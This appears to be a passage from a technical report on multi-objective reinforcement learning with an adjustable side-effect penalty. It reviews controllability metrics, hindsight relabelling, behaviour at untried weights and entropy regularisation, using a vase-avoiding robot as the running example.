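Of the three methods, only the conditioned agent can respond to a change of weights, so a measure of controllability should at least rank it first. For each method and game, the researchers trained 30 agents from different random seeds, then selected the best runs by game performance and by return at equal weights. They tested the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and ran the other two methods for 30 matching batches of episodes.

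| Game | Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO | 1.330 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| MOBA | Without weights | 0.345 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| MOBA | With weights | 0.365 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| Snake | Without weights | 0.310 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| Snake | With weights | 1.021 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
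| Tetris | Without weights | 0.118 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| Tetris | With weights | 0.428 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

In MOBA and Snake, PPO beat the conditioned agent on hypervolume and expected utility, even though its behaviour did not depend on the weights. In Snake, it also matched the conditioned agent's cosine similarity. A fourth standard measure, sparsity, is based on the gaps between neighbouring outcomes, with smaller gaps scoring better. The conditioned agent had the worst sparsity score in every game because its outcomes were more spread out.

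The comparison with PPO is confounded because PPO may simply play better. The two multi-objective versions are more comparable, and the conditioned agent did better than the other on all three measures in every game. But its lead in MOBA hypervolume was only 6%, and a developer who has trained a single agent has no comparable version to test it against.

Rank correlation gives a more detailed picture of the conditioned agent:

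| Game | Objective and correlation | Objective and correlation | Objective and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Gaining experience, 0.737 | Avoiding death, 0.520 | Destroying towers, 0.056 |
| Snake | Avoiding death, 0.959 | Eating food, −0.160 | Eating remains, −0.655 |
| Tetris | Clearing several lines, 0.874 | Dropping pieces fast, 0.733 | Rotating pieces, 0.695 |

In MOBA, raising the weight on towers did not consistently change the return from towers. In Snake, raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains usually led the agent to earn less from them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design. One possible cause is that the weights sum to 1, so an agent with most of the weight on remains has little reason to avoid collisions, and it can't eat any more remains once it dies. Averaging the correlations would hide these differences. The mean of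 Snake's three correlations is 0.05, which would make the agent appear to barely respond to the weights, although control over collisions is almost perfect.

For an exactly optimal agent, raising the weight on an objective never lowers the return on that objective, provided the other weights keep their proportions. The 30 weight vectors also varied those proportions, so even an optimal agent might show a correlation below 1 between weight and return, but a correlation as low as −0.655 is hard to explain that way.

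The two objectives closest to a safety penalty, avoiding death in MOBA and in Snake, both responded to their weights in the right direction. However, the published correlations come from runs selected without regard to controllability, so they do not show how often a new training run would respond as well. Tetris was the only game with three strong correlations. It was also the only one in which the researchers tuned the training settings for the conditioned agent, and it had at least six times as many training steps as the others.

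They also changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, from equal weights on fast drops and line clearing to all the weight on rotation. The agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps. An operator who raises the penalty weight in an emergency might face the same delay.

### Relabelling with the achieved trade-off

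Some weight-conditioned agents respond poorly to changes in the weight because their training concentrated on a small part of the weight range. This can happen even when the developer samples the whole range, if the algorithm later relabels its stored data with different weights.

Hindsight relabelling comes from tasks where an agent must reach a goal. A robot that heads for the door but ends up at the window has failed, but its path is still a valid example of how to reach the window. The algorithm can therefore store the path again with the window as the goal. With weights, the algorithm replaces the requested weights with ones calculated from the trade-off the agent achieved.

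*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2026) added relabelling of this kind to an existing method, CAPQL. After 300,000 training steps, hypervolume was higher than with CAPQL alone on five of six simulated movement tasks, and expected utility was higher on four. On a humanoid task, expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613.

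Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that hindsight relabelling is often harmful. They tested four algorithms in nine environments, 36 settings in all, mostly with 16 random seeds each. Relabelling lowered expected utility in 19 settings, raised it in one and made no clear difference in 16. The effect, measured as the difference in mean scores divided by the pooled standard deviation, ranged from −4.03 to +1.03.

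The analogy with goals fails because the trade-off an agent produces may be one that nobody would choose. Suppose a hopping robot has to balance speed against energy use and falls over after a few steps. Its shuffle has some ratio of speed to energy, but a robot trained for the matching weights would not shuffle and fall. Relabelling nevertheless treats the shuffle as an example of correct behaviour for those weights. After many such episodes, the stored data cluster around the few trade-offs that the agent happened to produce, and the network learns little about the rest. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse.

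They measured the loss as the share of weights at which the agent's scalarised value fell below 90% of what it reached without relabelling. In the 19 harmed settings this share averaged 69%. The measure comes from the same outcomes as the harm itself, so it describes the collapse without proving its cause. Other tests give better evidence:

- Calculating the achieved trade-off from the rest of the episode, which is less noisy than using a single step, recovered only 7% of the loss on the hopper.
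- In 34 of the 36 settings, the network's prediction errors were smaller on relabelled data than on the original data. It had learned the relabelled trade-offs well, at the expense of the others.
- On the hopper, relabelling up to half of the data did no harm. Relabelling three quarters had an effect of −0.49, and relabelling everything had an effect of −3.48.

The last result may explain why Shianifar and colleagues saw gains. They filled between 30% and 70% of each training batch with relabelled steps, and many of the new weights were random ones close to those requested. Choosing new weights without regard to the outcome also seems safer, since Bonin and colleagues found no clear effect in either of two environments when they relabelled steps with uniformly random weights.

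### Why penalties are especially exposed

The standard way to turn an achieved outcome into weights is to set negative returns to zero and divide each return by their total, so that the weights sum to 1. A penalty's return is never positive, so this conversion always gives the penalty a weight of zero.

For the vase robot, the detour has the return vector (7, −2). The conversion changes this to (7, 0) and then to weights of (1, 0), which means λ = 0. Going through the vase has the return vector (10, −8), which also becomes (1, 0). The algorithm would therefore store both the careful run and the destructive one as examples of what to do when the penalty does not matter. No relabelled step would have a positive λ, however cautious the robot had been, unless the robot earned nothing and the algorithm fell back on equal weights.

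Bonin and colleagues found this fault in four environments with a cost objective, where between 86% and 100% of the relabelled weights were either equal or entirely on one objective. They corrected it by rescaling each objective between its lowest and highest observed values first. The detour then becomes (0.7, 0.75), or λ ≈ 1.07, which is within the range where it is the best plan. The correction removed much of the harm for CAPQL:

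| Environment | Effect with negative returns set to zero | Effect with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.41 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | −1.50 | −0.48 |
| Cheetah | −1.80 | −0.63 |
| Walker | −12.0 | −2.16 |
| Hopper (no cost objective) | −2.01 | −3.48 |

The walker's runs varied unusually little, which inflates its −12.0. All 19 harmed settings come from experiments with rescaling, which removes the fault, so the collapse is a separate problem.

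Shianifar and colleagues use a smoother conversion that never gives exactly zero, but it turns a return of −5 into about 0.007 before normalising, so their outcome-based relabelling would still give a large penalty almost no weight.

### Mixing requested and achieved weights

Bonin and colleagues' repair is to move the requested weights only part of the way towards the achieved ones:

w_used = 0.75 × w_requested + 0.25 × w_achieved.

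If the requested weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the achieved weights are (1, 0), training uses (0.625, 0.375), so λ falls from 1 to 0.6 rather than to 0. The stored weights stay spread out because each comes mostly from the original request.

With the same 25% share everywhere, mixing repaired 16 of the 19 harmed settings, and in the other three the original harm had been small. The proportion of neglected weights fell from 69% to 6%. In the one setting where relabelling had helped, the benefit grew from +1.03 to +2.42. Of the 16 neutral settings, 15 stayed neutral and one became worse (−0.66). An alternative that rejected relabelled steps with large prediction errors recovered only 62% of the loss on two of the tasks, which is consistent with noisy data not being the main problem.

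A developer who relabels data for an adjustable penalty needs both the mixing and the rescaling. If the achieved penalty weight is always zero, mixing alone caps the relabelled penalty weight at 0.75, so no relabelled step has a λ above 3 and the data lacks the most cautious part of the range. All of these tests used simulated movement tasks with two or three objectives, and none of the penalties measured side effects.

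### Rewarding differences between weights

A network can also lose part of its range without any relabelling, by settling on one safe average behaviour. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, counter this with a diversity term in their method, D3PO. For each weight vector w in training, the algorithm makes a slightly different one, w′, and adds this penalty to the loss:

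(KL(π(·|s, w) ‖ π(·|s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)².

Here ‖w − w′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, and α sets how large the KL divergence, which measures the difference in action probabilities, should be relative to that sum. With α = 1, moving from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.48, 0.52) should produce a KL of 0.04. The penalty applies to a network whose behaviour does not change with the weights, which has a KL of 0, and to one whose behaviour changes too much.

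Ambadkar and colleagues tested the term by removing it, with 1.5 million training steps and five seeds. On a humanoid balancing speed against energy use, removing the term reduced hypervolume from 376,000 to 232,000 and expected utility from 511 to 383. The front also collapsed to a single outcome, which gave it a sparsity of zero, nominally the best possible score. On two other robots, a hopper and an ant, the term raised hypervolume by only about 7% and 3%. Multiplying the term's strength by 100 changed the humanoid's hypervolume by no more than about 1%. The front collapsed again with α = 0, which rewards identical behaviour at neighbouring weights.

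D3PO also changes when PPO applies its limit on how far one update can change an action's probability. Suppose an action earns 1 more task reward than average and incurs 0.9 more penalty, and each has a weight of 0.5. If the algorithm merges them first, the advantage is only 0.05, and PPO makes no further change once the limit is reached. D3PO applies the limit to each objective before weighting, so the penalty's contribution of −0.45 still affects the update. Without this change, the humanoid's front collapsed even with the diversity term.

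With both changes and 5 million steps, D3PO reached a hypervolume of 403,000 on the humanoid, compared with 208,000 for the best of five earlier methods. But Ambadkar and colleagues report no rank correlations, and the diversity term does not depend on the direction in which behaviour changes. A robot that became bolder as λ rose could satisfy the term just as well, so the rest of the loss has to determine the correct direction.

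The term can also conflict with the best behaviour. The vase robot should take the same detour at every λ between 0.5 and 3.5, yet the term penalises it for not changing over that range. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the task objectives to outweigh the term when an environment has only a few good solutions.

### Order without size

A rank correlation would show whether D3PO's behaviour moves in the right direction, but not by how much. Consider three invented robots, each tested at six settings from the boldest to the most cautious:

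| Robot | Impact at each setting | Rank correlation between λ and low impact |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 8, 6.4, 4.8, 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 1 |
| Abrupt | 8, 7.9, 7.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1 |
| Almost unresponsive | 8, 7.99, 7.98, 7.97, 7.96, 7.95 | 1 |

All three robots get a perfect score because their impact always falls as the weight rises. Yet almost all of the second robot's fall happens between two neighbouring settings, and the third would break the vase at every setting. Jiang and colleagues describe their ordering score as "magnitude-agnostic" and recommend using it alongside hypervolume, but neither measure shows where a jump occurs. Sweeps that look smooth can also hide jumps.

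Ties lower the rank correlation even when the behaviour is right. Across ten evenly spaced penalty shares from 0.05 to 0.95, the optimal vase robot goes through the vase at three, takes the detour at five and stands still at two. Its rank correlation is about 0.92, lower than that of the almost unresponsive robot.

The rank correlation can also be high when one setting is dangerous. Suppose a robot's impact falls steadily over the first 29 of 30 settings but is highest at the last, most cautious one. Its rank correlation is still 0.81, higher than the conditioned agent's score for dropping or rotating pieces in Tetris. An operator would need to see the measured impact at each setting to notice the problem.

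## Behaviour at weights never tried

λ is a continuous setting, so a developer can measure only some of its values, and an operator will eventually choose one that nobody has measured. How far the operator can trust the robot there depends on what makes the setting new. In the examples below, a developer has trained a robot in single-storey houses, on values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and kept λ fixed during each episode.

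| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| A weight between the sampled ones | λ = 2.37, when training drew 2.3 and 2.4 |
| A weight outside the sampled range | λ = 50 |
| A change of weight during an episode | λ rises from 0.4 to 1 when the robot is already beside the vase |
| The states, at a familiar weight | λ = 1 in a house with stairs |

Researchers call a test between the sampled weights interpolation and a test outside their range extrapolation. Most published experiments concern one of these two.

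### How often training visits each weight

The distribution from which training draws its weights decides how much practice the network gets at each level of caution. Drawing the penalty's share of the weight vector uniformly makes high values of λ rare, but other distributions give very different results:

| Range of λ | Penalty share uniform from 0 to 1 | λ uniform from 0 to 10 | λ log-uniform from 0.01 to 100 |
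|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 41% | 9% | 25% |
| 1 to 10 | 41% | 90% | 25% |
| Above 10 | 9% | 0% | 25% |

The vase robot should go through the vase when λ is below 0.5. With a uniform penalty share, a third of its training episodes fall in that range, but with λ uniform from 0 to 10, only 5% do. The best distribution depends on where the breakpoints are, which the developer usually doesn't know. LION samples the two extremes more often, which leaves the middle of the range thinly covered.

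Some developers use a fixed grid instead. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 11 weight vectors, evenly spaced from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the two weights applied to a task and a penalty, the grid would give λ = 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9, plus a setting with no weight on the task. Every finite λ above 9 would fall between the last two grid points. A test at λ = 50 would therefore count as interpolation between weight vectors, although 50 is more than five times the largest finite λ in training.

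The network may also be trained on different weights from those the operator will use. CAPQL, which Bonin and colleagues tested, draws its training weights from a cone around equal weights, so a very high or very low λ may lie outside the training range even though the network accepts it. Relabelling can narrow the range further. Bonin and colleagues recomputed the agent's score at each weight in four settings where relabelling had clearly done harm. In three of them, the score held up near the trade-off the agent had actually achieved and fell steeply elsewhere.

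### Reusing old policies at a new weight

Anyone who has measured a fixed policy's return and impact separately can calculate its score at any penalty weight λ without running the policy again, because raising λ by 0.1 lowers the score by a tenth of the impact.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method for new reward functions on this fact. They describe each step by a vector of features φ and assume that the reward is w·φ. For a task and a penalty, the features are the task reward and the negated penalty. The successor features of an action are the discounted sum of features to expect after taking it and then following policy π:

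ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

The action's value at any weight vector is then ψ(s, a)·w. When w changes, the agent keeps ψ and recalculates the product.

At every step, an agent with several stored policies can use these values to score each action under each policy at the new weight, then take the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that, if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. It can be better than all of them, for example when one stored policy is best in the kitchen and another in the hall. GPI-PD, which Bonin and colleagues also tested, does the same with a single conditioned network. It feeds the network a set of weights it has already learned, scores all the resulting estimates at the operator's weight and takes the best action.

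If the stored policies are optimal for their own weights, the loss compared with the best possible policy at the new weight is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε),

where d is the distance from the new weight vector to the nearest one with a stored policy, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and ε is the largest error in any value estimate.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two reward functions. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in the supplement to *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, start from δ, the largest difference between the two rewards for any state and action. The discounted differences over an episode add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), so a fixed policy's value changes by at most that much. The best policy at the new weight therefore loses at most δ/(1 − γ) when scored at the old weight, where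 the stored policy does at least as well. The stored policy loses at most another δ/(1 − γ) when scored at the new weight, so its value there is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy.

With a discount factor of 0.99, features of length at most 1, exact value estimates and a distance of 0.05, the bound is 10, in a problem where returns can reach 100. If each value estimate can also be wrong by 0.05, the bound doubles to 20. With two objectives, 15 evenly spaced policies are enough to keep every weight vector within 0.05 of a stored one, but lowering the bound from 10 to 1 takes 142 policies. A distance of 0.05 covers a wider range of λ when λ is larger. It extends from λ = 1 to about 1.15, but from λ = 9 to about 14.5.

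The bound can greatly overestimate the loss. Barreto and colleagues tested a simulated robotic arm with 12 target positions but trained it on only four. The features were the negated distances to the targets, and each weight vector put all its weight on one target. Every untrained weight vector was therefore √2 away from every trained one, which made the bound larger than any possible loss. Yet the agent's performance on the untrained targets improved as it learned the others, probably because reaching for different targets takes similar skills.

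In a second test, an agent collected good objects and avoided bad ones while the value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies. But the agent kept learning after each change, so this result shows faster adaptation and is only weak evidence of how an agent behaves at a new weight before any training there.

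The guarantee requires that the environment respond to actions as before, that the reward be an exact weighted sum of the features, and that value errors stay below ε for every state and action. The proof also relies on a comparison between policies, which an ordinary conditioned network does not make; it outputs whatever action its parameters give for the new input. Kubo and colleagues point out that earlier single-network methods typically assume, without verifying it, that the policy varies regularly with the weights.

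*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies what guarantees a single dataset can provide for all weights at once. The learner can query a simulator for the outcome of a given state and action. After collecting one dataset this way, it can find a policy for any linear weight vector without using the simulator again. In principle, a developer therefore need not collect separate data for every weight. A robot learning in a real house has no such simulator and can observe only the consequences of the actions it takes.

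### Near-optimal score, large impact

These guarantees all concern the scalarised value, but an operator who raises λ to protect a vase cares about impact. A policy can have nearly the best scalarised value and still have far more impact than the best policy.

Suppose a policy with return R and impact P is within ε of the best score at λ, so that R − λP ≥ V(λ) − ε. At a smaller weight λ′, it cannot beat the best score, so R − λ′P ≤ V(λ′). Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

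P ≤ (V(λ′) − V(λ) + ε)/(λ − λ′).

This holds for every λ′ below λ, and the λ′ that gives the smallest number is the most informative.

For the vase robot at λ = 0.6, the best plan is the detour, with a score of 5.8 and an impact of 2. The best score at λ′ = 0.5 is 6, so a policy that falls 0.3 short of the best score at λ = 0.6 can have an average impact of at most (6 − 5.8 + 0.3)/0.1 = 5. A robot reaches this limit if it breaks the vase in half of its runs and takes the detour in the rest. Its average impact is then 5, and its score is 5.5, about 95% of the best.

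The same shortfall is much less dangerous further from the breakpoint at 0.5:

| λ | Impact of the best plan | Highest impact with a shortfall of 0.1 | Highest impact with a shortfall of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.07 | 2.2 |

An operator can rarely calculate these limits, because they require the best possible score at λ′, and a trained agent's score gives only a lower bound on it. However, λ′ = 0 is often usable, because V(0) is the highest possible task return, which a designer may know. For the vase robot at λ = 0.6, this gives a limit of (10 − 5.8 + 0.3)/0.6 = 7.5, only slightly below the worst plan's impact of 8.

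Adding the bound for generalised policy improvement weakens the limit further. At λ = 1, a loss of 10 in the weighted sum is a loss of 20 in (return − λ × penalty), which is 1 + λ times the weighted sum. In a comparison with λ′ = 0.5, this loss raises the limit on impact by 20/0.5 = 40, in a problem where the total penalty cannot exceed 100.

### Experiments that hold out weights

Fumarola and Ruan's test of the mood-conditioned agent at 96 other moods and He and colleagues' test of their language model were both tests of interpolation. He and colleagues gave the model four random sets of weight vectors that were not among the 11 used in training. They used two pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. The second pair more closely resembles a penalty and a task. They report no obvious loss of performance, and the rewards still followed the order of the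 weights. The model also outperformed an earlier method, RiC, in most cases.

This was a mild test because no weight vector could differ from a trained one by more than 0.05 on either objective. The scores came from reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. He and colleagues also trained the model to keep its average rewards close to the weights, so a weight of 0.7 on humour sets a target of about 0.7 for the average humour reward. This encourages evenly spaced outcomes between the trained settings, which "reward minus λ times penalty" does not.

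Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MODULI*, tested both interpolation and extrapolation using logged runs of six simulated robots, each run labelled with its weights. They removed runs from one version of the logs to leave gaps between the remaining weights, and from another version at both ends of the range. Their planner is a diffusion model, which uses the requested weights to guide it as it refines random noise step by step into a sequence of future states.

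They then measured how far the robot's returns at the missing weights were from the best returns a separate network predicted for those weights. The table gives the average squared distance for each version of the logs, and the change in hypervolume from the version with gaps to the version without ends.

| Robot | Deviation with gaps | Deviation with ends missing | Change in hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
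| Ant | 140 | 250 | −0.5% |
| Cheetah | 70 | 170 | −0.3% |
| Hopper | 220 | 2,420 | −1.4% |
| Swimmer | 6 | 10 | −0.9% |
| Walker | 150 | 280 | −1.9% |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,280 | 2,380 | −1.7% |

Extrapolation was worse than interpolation for every robot. For the two-objective hopper, the deviation was 11 times as large, yet hypervolume fell by only 1.4%, so a developer who looked only at hypervolume would have missed the problem. The size of the difference is uncertain because the predicted best returns may be less accurate at the ends of the range.

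The methods also failed in different ways at weights missing from the logs. A policy that imitated the logs earned very low returns that did not match the request. An earlier conditioned method did better, but most of its results still did not meet the requested trade-off. Yuan and colleagues' planner, without further help, tended to behave much as it did at the nearest weight in the logs. An operator who asked such an agent for λ = 50 might get the caution it had learned at λ = 10, with no sign that the setting had stopped working.

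To counter this, they trained a second network on how the planner's output changes when the weight rises slightly. Beyond the logged range, the agent starts from the nearest known weight and continues this change in proportion to the distance. This addition raised hypervolume and lowered the deviation in most of the nine tasks where they tested it. The approach relies on the trend continuing. The vase robot's best plan is the same at every λ between 0.5 and 3.5, so the trend in that range is zero, and extending it would miss the switch to breaking the vase below 0.5 or stopping altogether above 3.5.

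Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used the same six robots and two ways of removing weights. They trained their policy, FP2, first on all the remaining logs and then on the best runs among them. They checked whether behaviour matched the requested weights by comparing the direction of the robot's returns with that of a reference outcome for those weights. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0.5 means they are at right angles.

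On the missing weights in the version with gaps, FP2 scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for four of the robots, 0.85 for the ant and only 0.54 for the two-objective hopper. A further 1,000 training steps on the missing weights raised the hopper's score only to 0.60, and its hypervolume fell slightly. In the main comparison, training on the best runs had improved the hopper's outcomes, raising hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08 (in tens of millions), but those outcomes matched the requests less closely, with the direction score falling from 0.92 to 0.56.

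Interpolation can be harder than extrapolation, as it was for the hopper. Its direction score was 0.96 with the ends of the weight range missing from training, but much worse with gaps inside the range. The reason is unclear, and the averages come from only three training runs. Like cosine similarity, the direction score doesn't show which objective a robot has favoured too much. Neither study measured side effects.

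### Changing the weight during an episode

A network that receives the full state as input does not also need the previous penalty weight. After the weight changes, the network should choose the best action for the current state at the new weight, but its training may never have included that state at that weight.

Suppose the developer trained the vase robot with one λ per episode. At λ = 1, it learned to take the detour at the first fork, so it stopped visiting the narrow aisle beside the vase. At λ = 0.4, it drives straight down that aisle. If the operator raises λ from 0.4 to 1 when the robot is halfway along, the weight and the place both appeared in training, but the combination is new. The network has to extrapolate how a cautious robot should reverse out of a tight space.

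Algorithms that apply new weights to stored steps, such as those based on Q-learning, partly avoid this problem because they can learn about the aisle at λ = 1 from data collected at λ = 0.4. A developer using PPO can change the weight at random moments during training, so that the robot practises recovering from positions it reached under a lower weight. Even then, the measurements at fixed weights do not limit the impact of an episode in which the weight changes. If the robot scuffs the floor on its way down the aisle, for an impact of 1, and then takes the detour, its total impact is 3, compared with 2 if λ had been 1 from the start.

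### Familiar weights in unfamiliar states

Sampling λ densely does not prepare the robot for a new house. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier research on generalisation had always assumed a single reward. It argues that generalisation is harder with several objectives, because the agent needs good policies for a whole range of trade-offs in each new environment. The paper provides a benchmark of environments with adjustable configurations to measure this kind of generalisation.

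Even an exactly optimal robot can behave differently at the same λ in a new place, because the breakpoints depend on the environment. In the original example, the detour lowers the return by 3 and avoids 6 units of impact, so the robot switches at λ = 0.5. In a larger house, where the detour lowers the return by 7 and avoids the same impact, it switches at about 1.17. An operator who had found λ = 1 safe in the first house would see the robot go through the vase in the second.

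A trained network can also fail because it lacks the necessary information. For example, changing λ will not make a robot avoid a vase it cannot sense. Nauman and colleagues switched humanoids between tasks, and some switches worked poorly. They say one reason is that the humanoids received no explicit information about their surroundings, such as whether the scene was empty or contained obstacles.

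Some training in the new environment helps. Yang and colleagues trained FP2 on five of their robots and then gave it 1,000 training steps on the sixth. It did better than both a version without those steps and one trained from scratch. An operator in a new house has no such data until the robot has worked there.

### When an untried weight is a reasonable risk

There are some strong reasons to trust a conditioned network at weights between those used in training. All the weights share one environment and most of the same skills. Each supported policy is best over a range of weights, so the same behaviour is usually best at two close weights. If training draws thousands of weights at random, a new weight is seldom far from one of them. In the experiments, average returns usually hold up well between trained weights.

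Rare failures barely change an average, however. Yuan and colleagues tested two-objective robots at 501 evenly spread weights. If a robot broke the vase at five of them where it should have taken the detour, its impact at those five would be 8 instead of 2, but its average impact over all 501 would rise by only 0.06. The failures are also likely to cluster near a breakpoint, where the two plans have almost equal scores and a small error in the network's estimates is enough to make the robot choose the wrong one. Testing more weights narrows the gaps in which a failure could go unnoticed, but the developer has to look at each result separately.

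Even for an optimal agent, measurements give an upper bound on impact only at weights above the lowest one measured. With a trained network, the more likely problem at very high weights is that raising the weight further no longer makes it more cautious.

An operator who wants low impact at an untried λ should therefore measure the impact at a considerably lower weight. Suppose the robot's impact was 2 at λ = 1, and its score is within 0.3 of the best at both λ = 1 and the untried weight. By the earlier inequality for imperfect policies, its impact can be at most 2.6 if the untried weight is 2. If the untried weight is only 1.1, the limit is 8, which is the impact of going through the vase.

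## Objectives that make the change gradual

The vase robot's impact drops from 8 to 2 at λ = 0.5 because the best plan changes there. More training cannot remove this drop, since a better-trained network only follows the best plan more closely. But a developer can train the robot on an objective whose optimum changes continuously with the weight. One such objective also rewards the robot for acting at random, and another replaces the weighted sum with a curved function of the returns.

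### Rewarding randomness

If the robot picks plan i with probability pᵢ, the randomness of its choice, or entropy, is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is 0 if it always picks the same plan and about 0.69 if it tosses a fair coin between two. Entropy regularisation, which the mood-conditioned agent also uses, adds the entropy to the objective, multiplied by a temperature T. The best policy is then a softmax, which picks each plan with a probability proportional to

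exp(score/T).

Suppose T = 0.5. At λ = 0.4, going through the vase scores 6.8 and the detour scores 6.2, so the robot goes through the vase e^(0.6/0.5) ≈ 3.3 times as often as it takes the detour. It almost never stands still, so it goes through the vase in 77% of runs, and its expected impact is about 6.6. At λ = 0.5, the two plans score the same, so the robot takes each in half of its runs and the expected impact is 5. At λ = 0.6, the detour scores 0.6 higher, and the expected impact is about 3.4.

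Each run still has an impact of 8 or 2, but the chance of a broken vase falls gradually, from 77% to 50% to 23% over these three settings. With the original objective, the robot would never break the vase at λ = 0.6.

Training algorithms usually reward the entropy of each action rather than the entropy of the whole plan. The two are equivalent if the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, because the entropies of the actions then add up to the entropy of the plan.

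### Continuous but steep

A continuous change can still be too fast for an operator to control. As λ rises, the softmax robot's expected impact falls at a rate equal to the variance of its impact divided by T. At λ = 0.5 each run's impact is 3 above or below the average, so the variance is 9 and the rate at T = 0.5 is 18 per unit of λ. A lower temperature makes the change steeper:

| Temperature | Expected impact at λ = 0.49 | Expected impact at λ = 0.51 | Runs that break the vase at λ = 1 |
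|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.99 | 2.01 | Almost none |
| 0.05 | 6.61 | 3.39 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 5.18 | 4.82 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 17% |

At T = 0.01 there is technically no jump, but an operator turning λ from 0.49 to 0.51 could hardly tell the change from one. At T = 2 the change is gradual, but the robot breaks the vase in one run out of six at a setting where the optimal policy under the original objective would always take the detour.

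Entropy also raises the probability of outcomes that the robot can reach in many ways. Suppose it can hit the vase from the left or the right, with the same return and impact. The softmax counts these as two plans, so at λ = 0.5 the robot breaks the vase in two thirds of its runs instead of half. The weight at which a broken vase is as likely as a detour rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

### A bound on how fast the policy can change

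*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies why language models trained by reinforcement learning can change their behaviour abruptly after a small change in the reward. When two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy, as happens at a breakpoint. Choosing at random among tied actions does not remove the jump. A vase robot that tossed a coin at exactly λ = 0.5 would have an expected impact of 5 at that value, but its impact would still be 8 just below it and 2 just above it.

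With entropy regularisation, Xu proves that the optimal policy is Lipschitz continuous in the reward, which means that the policy changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the reward. In each state,

d(π₁, π₂) ≤ ‖R₁ − R₂‖ / (2T(1 − γ)).

Here d is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The term ‖R₁ − R₂‖ is the largest difference between the two rewards over all states and actions.

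The proof has two parts. A change in the reward can build up over future steps, but discounting limits the change in any action's value to 1/(1 − γ) times the reward change. The softmax then turns this change in values into a change in probabilities at most 1/(2T) times as large.

The theorem assumes that the state and action spaces are compact (roughly, closed and bounded), that rewards and transitions vary continuously, and that γ is below 1. Any problem with finitely many states and actions meets the first two conditions. The policy must also be exactly optimal for the regularised objective, and a trained network only approximates that optimal policy.

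Xu considers several reward models combined with fixed weights, whereas an operator who adjusts λ changes the weights. The bound still applies if "reward minus λ times penalty" counts as a single reward. Changing λ then changes this reward by at most the change in λ times the largest penalty in one step. With γ = 0.99, T = 0.5 and a penalty of at most 1 per step, the bound is 100 times the change in λ. The theorem therefore rules out a jump in behaviour, but it allows behaviour to change completely when λ changes by only 0.01, because the bound then reaches 1.

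Xu acknowledges that the policy gives up some reward for this stability and that its behaviour can become less decisive, an effect Xu calls "blurring". A language model may also give noticeable probability to flawed outputs if the reward model scores them almost as highly as good ones.

Developers of language models more often penalise departures from a base model. The softmax then multiplies each plan's probability under the base policy by exp(score/T). Suppose the base policy breaks the vase in 1% of runs and takes the detour in the rest. At λ = 0.4 and T = 0.5, the trained robot breaks it in about 3% of runs, compared with 77% under plain entropy regularisation. A cautious base policy can therefore make the randomness much less harmful, but it also means that the two plans become equally likely only when the operator lowers λ to about 0.12.

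### Entropy in a weight-conditioned agent

CAPQL, the method to which Shianifar and colleagues added relabelling, uses entropy to make a weight-conditioned agent's behaviour change continuously with the weights. Weighted sums select a corner of the Pareto front at almost every weight vector, a weakness that Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) wanted to avoid when they designed CAPQL in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

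CAPQL adds T times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities to the reward on every objective. Because the weights sum to 1, the scalarised reward gains the same bonus at every setting. The bonus makes the flat edges of the front bulge outwards, so each weight vector selects a single point. Lu and colleagues prove that in finite problems this point moves continuously with the weights and covers the whole front. However, this front counts the bonus as part of the returns. When measured without the bonus, the agent's returns can fall short of the best available.

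The continuity also helps training, because a network can fit a target that changes continuously with w more easily than one that jumps. Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, training it five times on each and averaging returns over ten random weight vectors. CAPQL outperformed earlier conditioned networks, including Yang and colleagues' envelope method, and its results varied less between training runs.

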